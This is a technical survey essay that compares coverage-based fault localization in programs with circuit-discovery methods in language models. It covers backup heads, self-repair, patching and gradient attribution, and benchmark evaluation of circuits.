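*How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* (2021) tests 52 formulas on Defects4J. Coincidental correctness strongly harmed 11 formulas and mildly harmed 37, including the nine most popular or effective ones. Dropping the coincidentally correct tests also made the rankings worse for a considerable number of programs, which can happen even if a tool identifies those tests perfectly. Suppose a correct line runs in one of two failing tests and in every coincidentally correct test, but in no other. Tarantula at first ranks it below the defect,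 but once the tool drops the coincidentally correct tests, both lines score 1.0. Choosing a good formula may therefore be safer than trying to remove these tests.

### Active components without the behavior

In a network, the closest match to a coincidentally correct test is a prompt on which a component is active but the behavior is absent. For example, a feature that detects repeated names would be active on the name task, but also on a sentence such as "John said that John was tired", which has no second name for the model to supply. Each prompt like this lowers the feature's suspiciousness score, even if the name task depends on the feature.

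Researchers can limit the problem through their choice of prompts. The contrast prompts of Wang and colleagues contain no repeated name, so they should leave such a feature inactive. But researchers cannot write the second check from the Defects4J study for a network, because it compares the state with what corrected code would produce. They can instead patch the feature on prompts without the behavior to see whether later parts of the network use it there.

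### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Patching can miss a component that contributes heavily to the output. If other components compensate for its loss, the output hardly changes. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

The best-known case is in the name task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Wang and colleagues had already identified these eight, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, by removing the Name Movers and looking for heads that then had a noticeable direct effect on the output.

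The backups are only part of the explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the score of the right name. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they have less to suppress once the Name Movers are removed.

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing a whole layer can trigger self-repair in later layers. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

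*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It compares a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head's output is replaced. If a head contributes 1.0 and the logit falls by only 0.3, the rest of the network has made up 0.7. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most, but the repair usually left a small, noticeable loss.

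Self-repair resembles strong coincidental correctness, since an internal value changes and the output doesn't. An infection in a program usually disappears because later code discards the difference, but in the name task later heads respond to the difference by changing what they write. Rescaling also contributes to self-repair, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before components read it, so removing one large output can increase the effect of the others.

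### Finding a backup that is not yet active

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head can be impossible to find by examining heads one at a time in the intact network. A completely dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant head in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it.

Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each head's effect twice:

score = effect of removing the head after the Name Movers are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

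A backup should have a high score, while a head that matters equally in both situations scores zero. The effect is the change in the model's whole set of next-token probabilities, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. Given a random backup and a random other head, CoAx ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

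Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair by removing the Name Movers and holding the top eight heads at their original outputs. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backup heads slightly worse than chance. The scores also transferred only weakly to other mechanisms. They agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

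*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the name "backup" doesn't fit all eight heads. Four of them behave like Name Movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Among the others, head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers stopped working, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The growth that Gong and colleagues measured across the group may therefore come mainly from heads that don't behave like Name Movers.

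The same paper shows that self-repair can badly distort a ranking. Restoring head 9.9 in the contrast run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Replacing it in the behavior run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth. The gap of −2.281 is an interaction effect, which measures how much the head's influence depends on activity in the rest of the network.

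Denoising, however, misses some components that noising finds. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. Restoring one of these heads alone has little effect, because the rest of the network is still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

Large groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it toward the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were replaced.

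### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers who study actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event, have long discussed similar cases. In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead, so the usual test, which asks whether the bottle would still have broken without her throw, implies that her throw made no difference. In overdetermination, the rocks hit at the same time, and either alone would have broken the bottle.

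One way to recover Suzy's role is to keep part of the actual situation fixed. In the first case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives.

| Case | Remove Suzy's throw | Also hold Billy's rock to what it actually did |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Bottle breaks | Bottle survives |
| Overdetermination | Bottle breaks | Bottle breaks |

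This doesn't work for overdetermination, because Billy's rock did hit the bottle, and the bottle survives only if both throws are removed. In a network, a dormant backup is like Billy's late rock, so a researcher can reveal the primary head's effect by preventing the backup from responding. If two heads are already doing the same job, the researcher has to patch both at once.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

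*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these relationships as logic gates, which specify how a receiver combines the inputs from several components. Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR to explain why noising and denoising give different results. Chen and colleagues add an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, and work out what each type of search finds.

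Their toy networks make the reasoning concrete. Each has two inputs that are normally 1, and x is their sum:

| Gate | Output | Both inputs | One input | Neither | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | both | one or none |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | one or none | both |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | both | both |

(In their ADDER network, one input is 1.5, which doesn't affect the argument.)

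Noising starts with both inputs on. ACDC then keeps only one input to the OR gate, as it does with any two edges that carry the same information. Gradient estimates miss both inputs because the OR gate's output is flat when both are on (x = 2). Denoising starts with both inputs off. In that case, ACDC keeps only one input to the AND gate, and gradient estimates miss both.

The smallest circuit that reproduces the behavior needs every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate, so searching for a small faithful circuit naturally leaves out backups. A circuit whose removal destroys the behavior instead needs every OR input but only one input from each AND gate.

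Chen and colleagues search for edges by both noising and denoising. They classify edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. In GPT-2 small, the OR edges they found for the name task mostly connected a receiver to several heads with the same function, while AND edges connected it to heads with different functions. For example, an S-Inhibition Head received OR edges from several heads that detect repetition.

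Combining the two searches produced circuits that were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and removing them damaged the behavior more. The circuits also varied less between random seeds, which is expected if the search no longer keeps only one arbitrary member of each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues' classification has weaknesses, though. According to their own analysis, a greedy denoising search keeps one input of an AND gate. Noising finds that input too, so the method would label it ADDER. The labels also depend on circuit size. If the noising circuit is large and the denoising circuit is small, many ADDER edges look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges. They also acknowledge that comparing two circuits cannot identify other relationships, such as XOR.

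### Pinning later components

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the solution to Suzy and Billy's case to circuits. When they patch a set of heads M, they also choose some later heads W, called witnesses, and pin them to their values from the original run. For noising, the effect becomes

Y(b) − Y(b; M←c, W←b)

The pinned heads cannot respond to the patch, so a backup among them cannot take over. On the name task, ordinary noising gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14. With pinning, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which matches their roles in the intact network.

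A researcher usually doesn't know which heads are backups, so the method averages over random choices of witnesses. Pinning every later head would be simpler but would hide indirect effects. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads would appear nearly useless if the Name Movers were pinned. Wang and colleagues' test of direct paths to the output has the same limitation.

The method also averages over sets of patched heads. If a set includes both a primary head and its backup, patching the set shows their joint effect without pinning. This also works for overdetermination, where pinning doesn't help.

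### JuntaLearner

Scoring every combination of patched and pinned heads is impossible in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program, JuntaLearner, to find the sets worth patching. It gives every head an adjustable score, initially zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest-scoring heads. Do this several times to get several sets.
2. Patch each set with contrast values in the behavior run, pinning some of the later heads if desired.
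3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that sets with large effects become more likely.

The set size k shrinks during training, going from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, while smaller sets help separate the important heads from those that happened to be selected with them. The final ranking comes from the gradients accumulated during training, with a limit on each step's contribution.

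Like JuntaLearner, Matryoshka attribution learns a ranking by patching sets of heads. JuntaLearner patches the heads in the circuit and rewards destroying the behavior, whereas Matryoshka attribution patches the heads outside the circuit and rewards preserving the behavior.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored how much of the behavior a circuit preserves on its own, how much of it removing the circuit destroys, and how much more the removal damages the chosen task than the others. Each score is an average over circuit sizes that gives more weight to small circuits, and the best possible score is 1.

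| Method | Behavior destroyed | Behavior preserved | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are somewhat inflated, because they use the best of dozens of settings tried for each task and model. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats exact patching on average, even though exact patching ignores interactions.

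Its advantage is clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where its average results across the tasks beat those of the attribution methods on all three measures. Its training time depends on a fixed budget rather than the number of heads. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, but it was two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

Training on shrinking sets improved all three scores in all three models compared with training on single heads throughout. By contrast, pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and the single setting chosen for each model pins no heads. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that this model may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not test this.

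## The methods compared on one small network

The methods described so far often disagree about GPT-2, and nobody understands GPT-2 well enough to say which is right. A network small enough to work out by hand avoids this problem. The one below is invented and is simpler than any trained model.

The network receives a cue x, which is 1 on the behavior prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. It has four components:

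- P, the primary component, outputs p = x.
- B, its backup, outputs b = x(1 − p), so it turns on only when the cue is present and P is off.
- S, a spectator, outputs s = x, but nothing reads its output.
- D outputs d = 1 on every prompt.

The output Y stands in for the logit difference:

Y = 2p + 2b + d

| Prompt | p | b | s | d | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior (x = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
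| Contrast (x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The behavior to explain is the difference of 2 between the runs. P supplies all of it, and B would supply it if P were off. D adds the same 1 to both runs, and S adds nothing. The methods give these results:

| Method | P | B | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dynamic slice | kept | kept | | kept |
| Ochiai | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Noising one component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
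| Denoising one component | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising with B held at 0 | 2 | | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate at the behavior prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate at the contrast prompt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta debugging from the contrast run | kept | | | |
| Greedy removal, trying B before P | kept | | | |
| Greedy removal, trying P before B | | kept | | |

### Tracing and counting

A plain slice contains everything that went into Y. Y reads p, b and d, so the slice keeps P, B and D and drops only S. It keeps B even though b was 0, and D even though d never changes, because reading a value is enough to create a dependence.

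More selective methods return smaller slices. A slicer that selects the terms of Y by size drops B at any threshold, because the terms are 2, 0 and 1. NNSlicer uses deviations from average activity instead. With equal numbers of the two prompts, p averages 0.5 and deviates by 0.5, while b and d don't deviate, so only P remains. Dual slicing also returns only P, because p is the only input to Y that differs between the runs. These smaller slices explain the difference of 2 better, but they would mislead someone who wanted to remove the behavior, since that also requires dealing with B.

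To calculate the Ochiai scores, suppose there are N behavior prompts and N contrast prompts, and a component counts as active when its output isn't zero. P and S are each active on every behavior prompt and no contrast prompt, so each scores N/√(N × N), or 1. D is active on all 2N prompts and scores N/√(N × 2N), or about 0.71. B is never active and scores 0.

Ochiai cannot distinguish S from P because it measures association, and both are equally associated with the behavior. More prompts would not help, since p and s both equal x on every prompt. The slice distinguishes them with a single run because it records that nothing reads S.

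### Replacing values

Noising P sets p to 0 while the cue stays at 1. B then outputs 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and Y is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, the same as before. Noising B or D changes nothing because each already has its contrast value, and noising S changes nothing because its output isn't used. A researcher who noised the components one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Noising P and B together lowers Y to 1, which removes the full difference.

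Denoising P sets p to 1 while the cue stays at 0. B remains off, and Y is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so denoising P alone restores the full difference.

Both results for P are correct. Y doesn't need P when the cue is present, because B takes over, but P's value is enough to produce the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as inputs to an OR gate. Denoising would find both inputs to a real OR gate, but here denoising misses B because B's value on the behavior prompt is 0, so copying that value into the contrast run restores nothing.

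*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives an example with the same structure, credited to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder is not the reason the hiker survived. Noising P similarly threatens to disrupt the output but also triggers the response that preserves it.

Measuring something other than the output can reveal the hidden link. Noising P leaves Y at 3 but raises b from 0 to 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* applies this idea to Pythia-70M, a small language model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Using the feature's activation as the target, instead of the output, revealed a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences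 of numbers, then increasing sequences.

Another way is to hold B at 0, its value in the original run. Noising P then lowers Y by 2, and this drop is P's contribution in that run. Noising P and B together is a test of what must be noised to remove the behavior. It also lowers Y by 2 here, because B's contrast value is also 0.

If a researcher replaces one component's output at a time with zero instead of its contrast value, only D has an effect. Y falls from 3 to 2, even though D has nothing to do with the difference between the prompts.

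The repair in this network is unusually complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of a lost contribution. If B had a weight of 1.4 instead of 2, noising P would lower Y by 0.6, a visible drop but much smaller than P's contribution of 2.

In GPT-2, too, removing one edge can have almost no effect while removing several together has a large one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied three edges that lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A simple backup doesn't fully explain this, because the edges form a single chain, and removing one should already break the chain.

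### Gradients

With x held fixed, Y depends on p as follows:

Y = 2p + 2x(1 − p) + 1

The gradient with respect to p is 2 − 2x, which is 0 at the behavior prompt and 2 at the contrast prompt. These estimates match exact noising and denoising because Y is linear in p when x is fixed. The gradient is zero at the behavior prompt because P raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through B, whereas with saturated attention the zero would be an approximation error.

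For the same reason, a more accurate estimate doesn't help. Zhang and Wang's reliability check would flag P, because it flags any component whose first estimate is zero. But the second derivative is also zero, so their correction adds nothing. They note that patching several components together introduces interaction terms, which their scores for single components leave out. Each term multiplies two components' activation differences between the prompts. B's difference is zero, so the term for P and B would be zero.

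Blocking the path through B reveals P. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recompute the gradient with each layer blocked in turn, add up the absolute values of the estimates, and divide by the number of layers minus one. If P and B are the only two layers, blocking P's own layer gives 0 and blocking B's gives 2, so P scores 2. In a 12-layer network where no other layer matters, P scores 2/11, or about 0.18, which is still above 0 but could fall below a cutoff. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance by its noising effect, so by their standard P's original score of 0 was correct.

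EAP-IG, which averages gradients at points between the two prompts, gives P a score of 1. The gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0 as the cue moves from 0 to 1, so its average is 1. The score is halfway between the noising and denoising effects. B is off on both real prompts but partly active between them, with an output of 0.25 at the midpoint.

### Searching for a set

Delta debugging starts from the contrast run and looks for the smallest set of values from the behavior run that raises Y to 3 when copied in. Only p and s differ between the runs, and copying p alone is enough, so the search returns P after at most two tests.

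In the other direction, delta debugging can't start, because it needs a full set of differences that produces the effect before it can shrink that set. Copying both differing values, p = 0 and s = 0, into the behavior run leaves Y at 3, because B turns on. If the search also treats components with unchanged values as candidates, it returns P and B, since holding both at their contrast values lowers Y to 1 and holding either one alone does not.

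This is the same problem as Sumner and Zhang's confounding from partial state replacement. Setting p to 0 while x is 1 creates a combination that neither original run had, and B responds to it. B is like a branch that the network takes only when x is 1 and p is 0. Both original runs skip that branch, so Sumner and Zhang's restrictions require the altered run to skip it too. P alone then passes the test in both directions.

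Greedy removal starts with the whole network and permanently sets a component to its contrast value if doing so leaves Y unchanged. It always removes S and D. If it tries B before P, it removes B and then has to keep P. If it tries P first, B turns on and Y stays the same, so it removes P and then has to keep B. Either one alone gives Y = 3, but B does nothing in the original network.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC avoids this because it removes edges rather than whole components. If ACDC cuts only the edge from P to the output, B still receives p = 1, so B stays off and Y falls to 1. ACDC therefore keeps P's edge, whichever edge it tries first. In GPT-2, however, the order affects the result. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the name task, changing the order in which it visits the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of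 them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

Chen and colleagues assign gate labels by comparing a noising search with a denoising search, but these labels don't identify B either. Greedy denoising always finds P when applied to whole components here. If greedy noising also keeps P, the method labels P as ADDER. If greedy noising keeps B instead, the method labels P as OR and B as AND. None of the three gates describes a component that turns on only when another one fails.

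### Requirements, costs and errors

In this table, n is the number of components and k is the number that matter. The passes counted for patching include the two original runs, one on each prompt.

| Method | Needs | Passes | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic slice | One run | 1 | A value that made no difference, such as b or d | Small contributions below the threshold |
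| Spectrum | Many labeled runs | 1 per prompt | A by-product, such as S | A component active on every prompt, or a dormant backup |
| Noising | A matched pair | n + 2 | A component that matters only in an unnatural mixture | A component with a backup |
| Denoising | A matched pair | n + 2 | A late component that passes on earlier work | A component that needs a partner |
| Noising with later components held fixed | A matched pair and a choice of what to hold | n + 2 per choice | A component whose loss the network would normally repair | A component that acts through a fixed one |
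| Gradient estimate | A matched pair and gradients | 3 | A component at an unusually sensitive point | Saturation or cancellation |
| Delta debugging | A matched pair and a pass-or-fail test | About 2k log₂ n to n² + 3n | Components whose effects cancel | A second sufficient cause |
| Greedy removal | A matched pair and a threshold | About n + 2 | A dormant backup | Whichever redundant component it tries first |

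### A filter, an intervention and a joint test

Given these compute requirements, a reasonable approach is to start with gradients, patch only the components that score well, and then test the chosen set as a whole. The first step matters most in large models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and patching each would take a separate pass.

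Computing gradients at both prompts takes four passes. In the invented network, the gradient at the contrast prompt finds P, which the gradient at the behavior prompt misses. For inputs to an AND gate, the reverse is true, so it makes sense to keep any component that scores well at either prompt. The filter should err toward keeping too many components, because patching can expose a false positive in one pass, while a discarded component is not tested again.

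Rough scores are good enough for this step. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a test in which edge attribution recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, even though its scores accounted for only about 27% of the variation in patching effects.

The researcher next noises and denoises each component that passes the filter. P has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 2, and this gap is a reason to look for a backup. The researcher can keep P noised and check which other components change. B's output rises from 0 to 1, and noising B as well lowers Y by 2, although noising B alone has no effect. This test recovers B, which the filter had discarded.

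A filter could also discard both P and B, as the gradient at the behavior prompt would. Kramár and colleagues check for missed components by patching random groups of the discarded ones. A component's score is the average effect of groups that include it minus the average effect of groups that don't. Suppose each component enters a group with probability q. Groups containing P have an average effect of 2q, because a fraction q of them also contain B, and groups without P have no effect. P and B therefore each score 2q, while S and D score 0.

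When q is one half, P and B both score 1, so the check finds a pair that noising one component at a time misses. In a large network, replacing half of the components would probably destroy most behaviors, so q has to be smaller. If q is 1%, a particular pair appears together in only one group in 10,000.

The last step is to test the chosen components together. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, usually of one component at a time, from confirmatory patching, which replaces everything outside a proposed circuit. They recommend similar prompts for exploration and a more varied set for confirmation, so the final test covers everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

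We can't choose between P and B by faithfulness alone, since either gives Y = 3 when every other component has its contrast value. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2. Two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, yet each reached 100% accuracy by itself. They argue that both are active in normal use and that neither is a dormant backup. Accuracy in isolation isn't enough to show this, because B would pass the same kind of test. But the two cases differ, because removing either circuit from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to about 46%, whereas removing P from the invented network changes nothing.

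The completeness test that Wang and colleagues introduced does find what is missing. It removes the same components from the proposed circuit and the full network, then compares their outputs. If the circuit is P alone, removing P leaves the circuit with Y = 1 and the full network with Y = 3, a gap of 2. A circuit containing only B fails the same way. If the circuit contains both P and B, the gap is 0 whichever of them is removed.

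Wang and colleagues also test minimality by checking that each component matters once some set of other components is removed. P and B each matter once the other is removed, so both stay. S would never matter, so a circuit that included it would fail this test.

Two components have only four possible sets of removals to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues checked random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built to maximize the gap.

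## How each field checks that it found the right place

Researchers can check a fault localizer by running it on a program whose defect they know and seeing how high the defective code ranks. Nobody knows in advance which components of a trained language model produce a behavior, so circuit researchers need something else to check a circuit against.

### Programs with known defects

Most early comparisons of fault localizers used the Siemens programs, which have only about 3,000 lines of code in total and defects that people inserted by hand. Defects4J has real defects from much larger programs. For each defect, it includes the faulty version, the corrected version, the minimized difference between them, and a set of tests, at least one of which fails on the faulty version.

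The usual measure, the EXAM score, is the rank of the defective statement divided by the number of statements in the program. Like Cleve and Zeller's measure for cause transitions, it represents the share of the code a programmer would have to read. In the median function, Ochiai ranks the defect first out of 12 lines, which is the best possible result and gives a score of 8.3%. In a program with 10,000 statements, the same score would mean reading 830 of them.

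Few programmers would read that many. Steimann and colleagues cite a 2011 user study by Parnin and Orso, which found that programmers go back to ordinary debugging if the first few statements on the list don't look promising. Moving the defect from rank 830 to rank 415 halves a localizer's EXAM score but probably wouldn't help any programmer find the defect.

Steimann and colleagues reply that we can learn little about a localizer from this reaction unless we also know how hard the defect was to find. Their proposed baseline is a programmer who takes the failing test that runs the fewest methods and reads those methods in random order. If one of the n methods is defective, the programmer reads an average of (n − 1)/2 correct methods before finding it. Tarantula did worse than this baseline on average in five of their ten Java programs. Ochiai did better on average in all ten, but worse on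 11% of the individual defects.

They also found that small samples give unreliable results. When they tested their modified Tarantula on samples of ten randomly chosen defects in the program Daikon, the programmer had to inspect 105 correct methods on average, with a standard deviation of 65 between samples. With samples of 300 defects, the standard deviation was 1.4.

Percentages can mislead too. With Tarantula, a programmer would inspect 111 correct methods in Daikon and only 13 in a smaller program, JExel. Yet the result for Daikon looks much better as a percentage, because those methods make up 0.8% of Daikon and 5.4% of JExel. Daikon's tests cover only 13% of its methods, and counting the untested code in the total makes the percentage smaller.

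### Inserted defects and real ones

Inserting defects automatically is the easiest way to get a large sample, but the best method for finding inserted defects may not be the best for real ones. Pearson, Campos and colleagues tested this on Defects4J in *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017). They checked ten claims from earlier papers that one localizer was better than another, testing each on 310 real defects and 2,995 artificial ones. They made the artificial defects by starting with the corrected programs and making small changes to the statements that had once been defective.

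These are some of the mean EXAM scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Artificial defects | Real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| DStar | 5.10% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Seven of the ten claims held up on the artificial defects, although most of the differences were negligible in size. None held up on the real defects, where four results were reversed and the other six differences were not statistically significant. The smaller number of real defects doesn't explain this, because the results for artificial defects stayed significant when Pearson and colleagues averaged them down to 310 data points.

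The performance of MUSE and Metallaxis, the two mutation-based methods, drops the most when they are tested on real defects instead of artificial ones. The artificial defects favored these methods because they work by making the same kind of change that created the defects. If a defect is itself a mutation, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, another mutation can undo it exactly and make every failing test pass. Almost no real defect can be undone this way.

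The choice of average also affects which method looks better. Metallaxis ranked the real defect higher than Ochiai did in 168 cases and lower in 124, but its mean score is nearly twice as bad. About 10% of real defects involve statements that a mutation tool cannot change, and Metallaxis puts these at the bottom of its list.

### Networks with a built-in circuit

The closest thing to an inserted defect is a circuit that somebody built into a network. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the program. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers from Tracr's standard examples. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens so far are x.

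A compiled network may be unlike a trained one. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits generated with Tracr. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than Subnetwork Probing, an older method, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of EAP-IG.

ACDC and EAP-IG performed very differently when Bayat Makou and colleagues used them on a copying task in Pythia, a family of ordinary trained language models. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. They attribute this to EAP-IG scoring each edge independently, so that the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. One task isn't enough to settle which method is better, but methods that tie on planted circuits evidently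 may not tie on natural ones, much as results on artificial defects may not carry over to real ones in fault localization.

*InterpBench* is most useful for ruling methods out. Its models are very small and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. A method that can't find the circuit in these models is unlikely to find one in a large model, but success here is weaker evidence that the method will work there.

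### Scoring circuits without a known answer

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores how well a circuit reproduces the behavior of ordinary language models. Researchers develop a method on public test data, then submit it for scoring on a private set, which makes it harder to tune the method to the data used for scoring.

The score builds on faithfulness. Let m be the logit difference of the full model, m₀ the logit difference with every component replaced, and m(C) the logit difference with everything outside circuit C replaced. Then:

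faithfulness f(C) = (m(C) − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A method has to provide circuits of many sizes, so that it can't win by choosing a convenient one. If Cₖ is its circuit with a fraction k of the model's edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means that they perform it about as well as the full model, so the two metrics can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, while another's have 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the rest. The second method has the better CPR, 1.0 compared with 0.8, but the worse CMD, 0.5 compared with 0.2. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the name task, so an incomplete circuit can raise a method's CPR.

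In the benchmark's original comparison, a version of EAP-IG had the best average. Later entries improved on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) identifies two particularly effective strategies: combining several methods, and discarding components whose contribution was unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass back through the network, had the best CMD on three of the five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. Learned rankings such as Matryoshka attribution have also done well since.

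None of these scores can establish that the model uses a given circuit, because a backup component that is normally inactive can score as well as the component it backs up.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the usual requirements into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

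- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse. The tests allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong. To get examples of such edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new edges.

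They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of x | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Years | fail | fail | fail |

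The induction and Python circuits come from toy transformers, while the names and years circuits come from GPT-2 small, so the results get worse as the models get more realistic. Removing about 20% of the edges from the names circuit, or about half from the years circuit, has little effect on that circuit's faithfulness.

The failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. Shi and colleagues also compared them with random circuits. The name circuit, which has only about 3% of the model's edges by Conmy and colleagues' count, was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

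The same comparison exposed a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage removing it does. For both names and years, replacing the entire model's activations with contrast values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same with the heads of the name circuit. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so it depends on the choice of replacement values.

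Passing one of the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing it. Their null hypotheses are that the circuit is equivalent and that it is independent, so a circuit can also pass because there were too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

### Several circuits, one behavior

All these checks would be easier to interpret if only one circuit could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained one such network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time.

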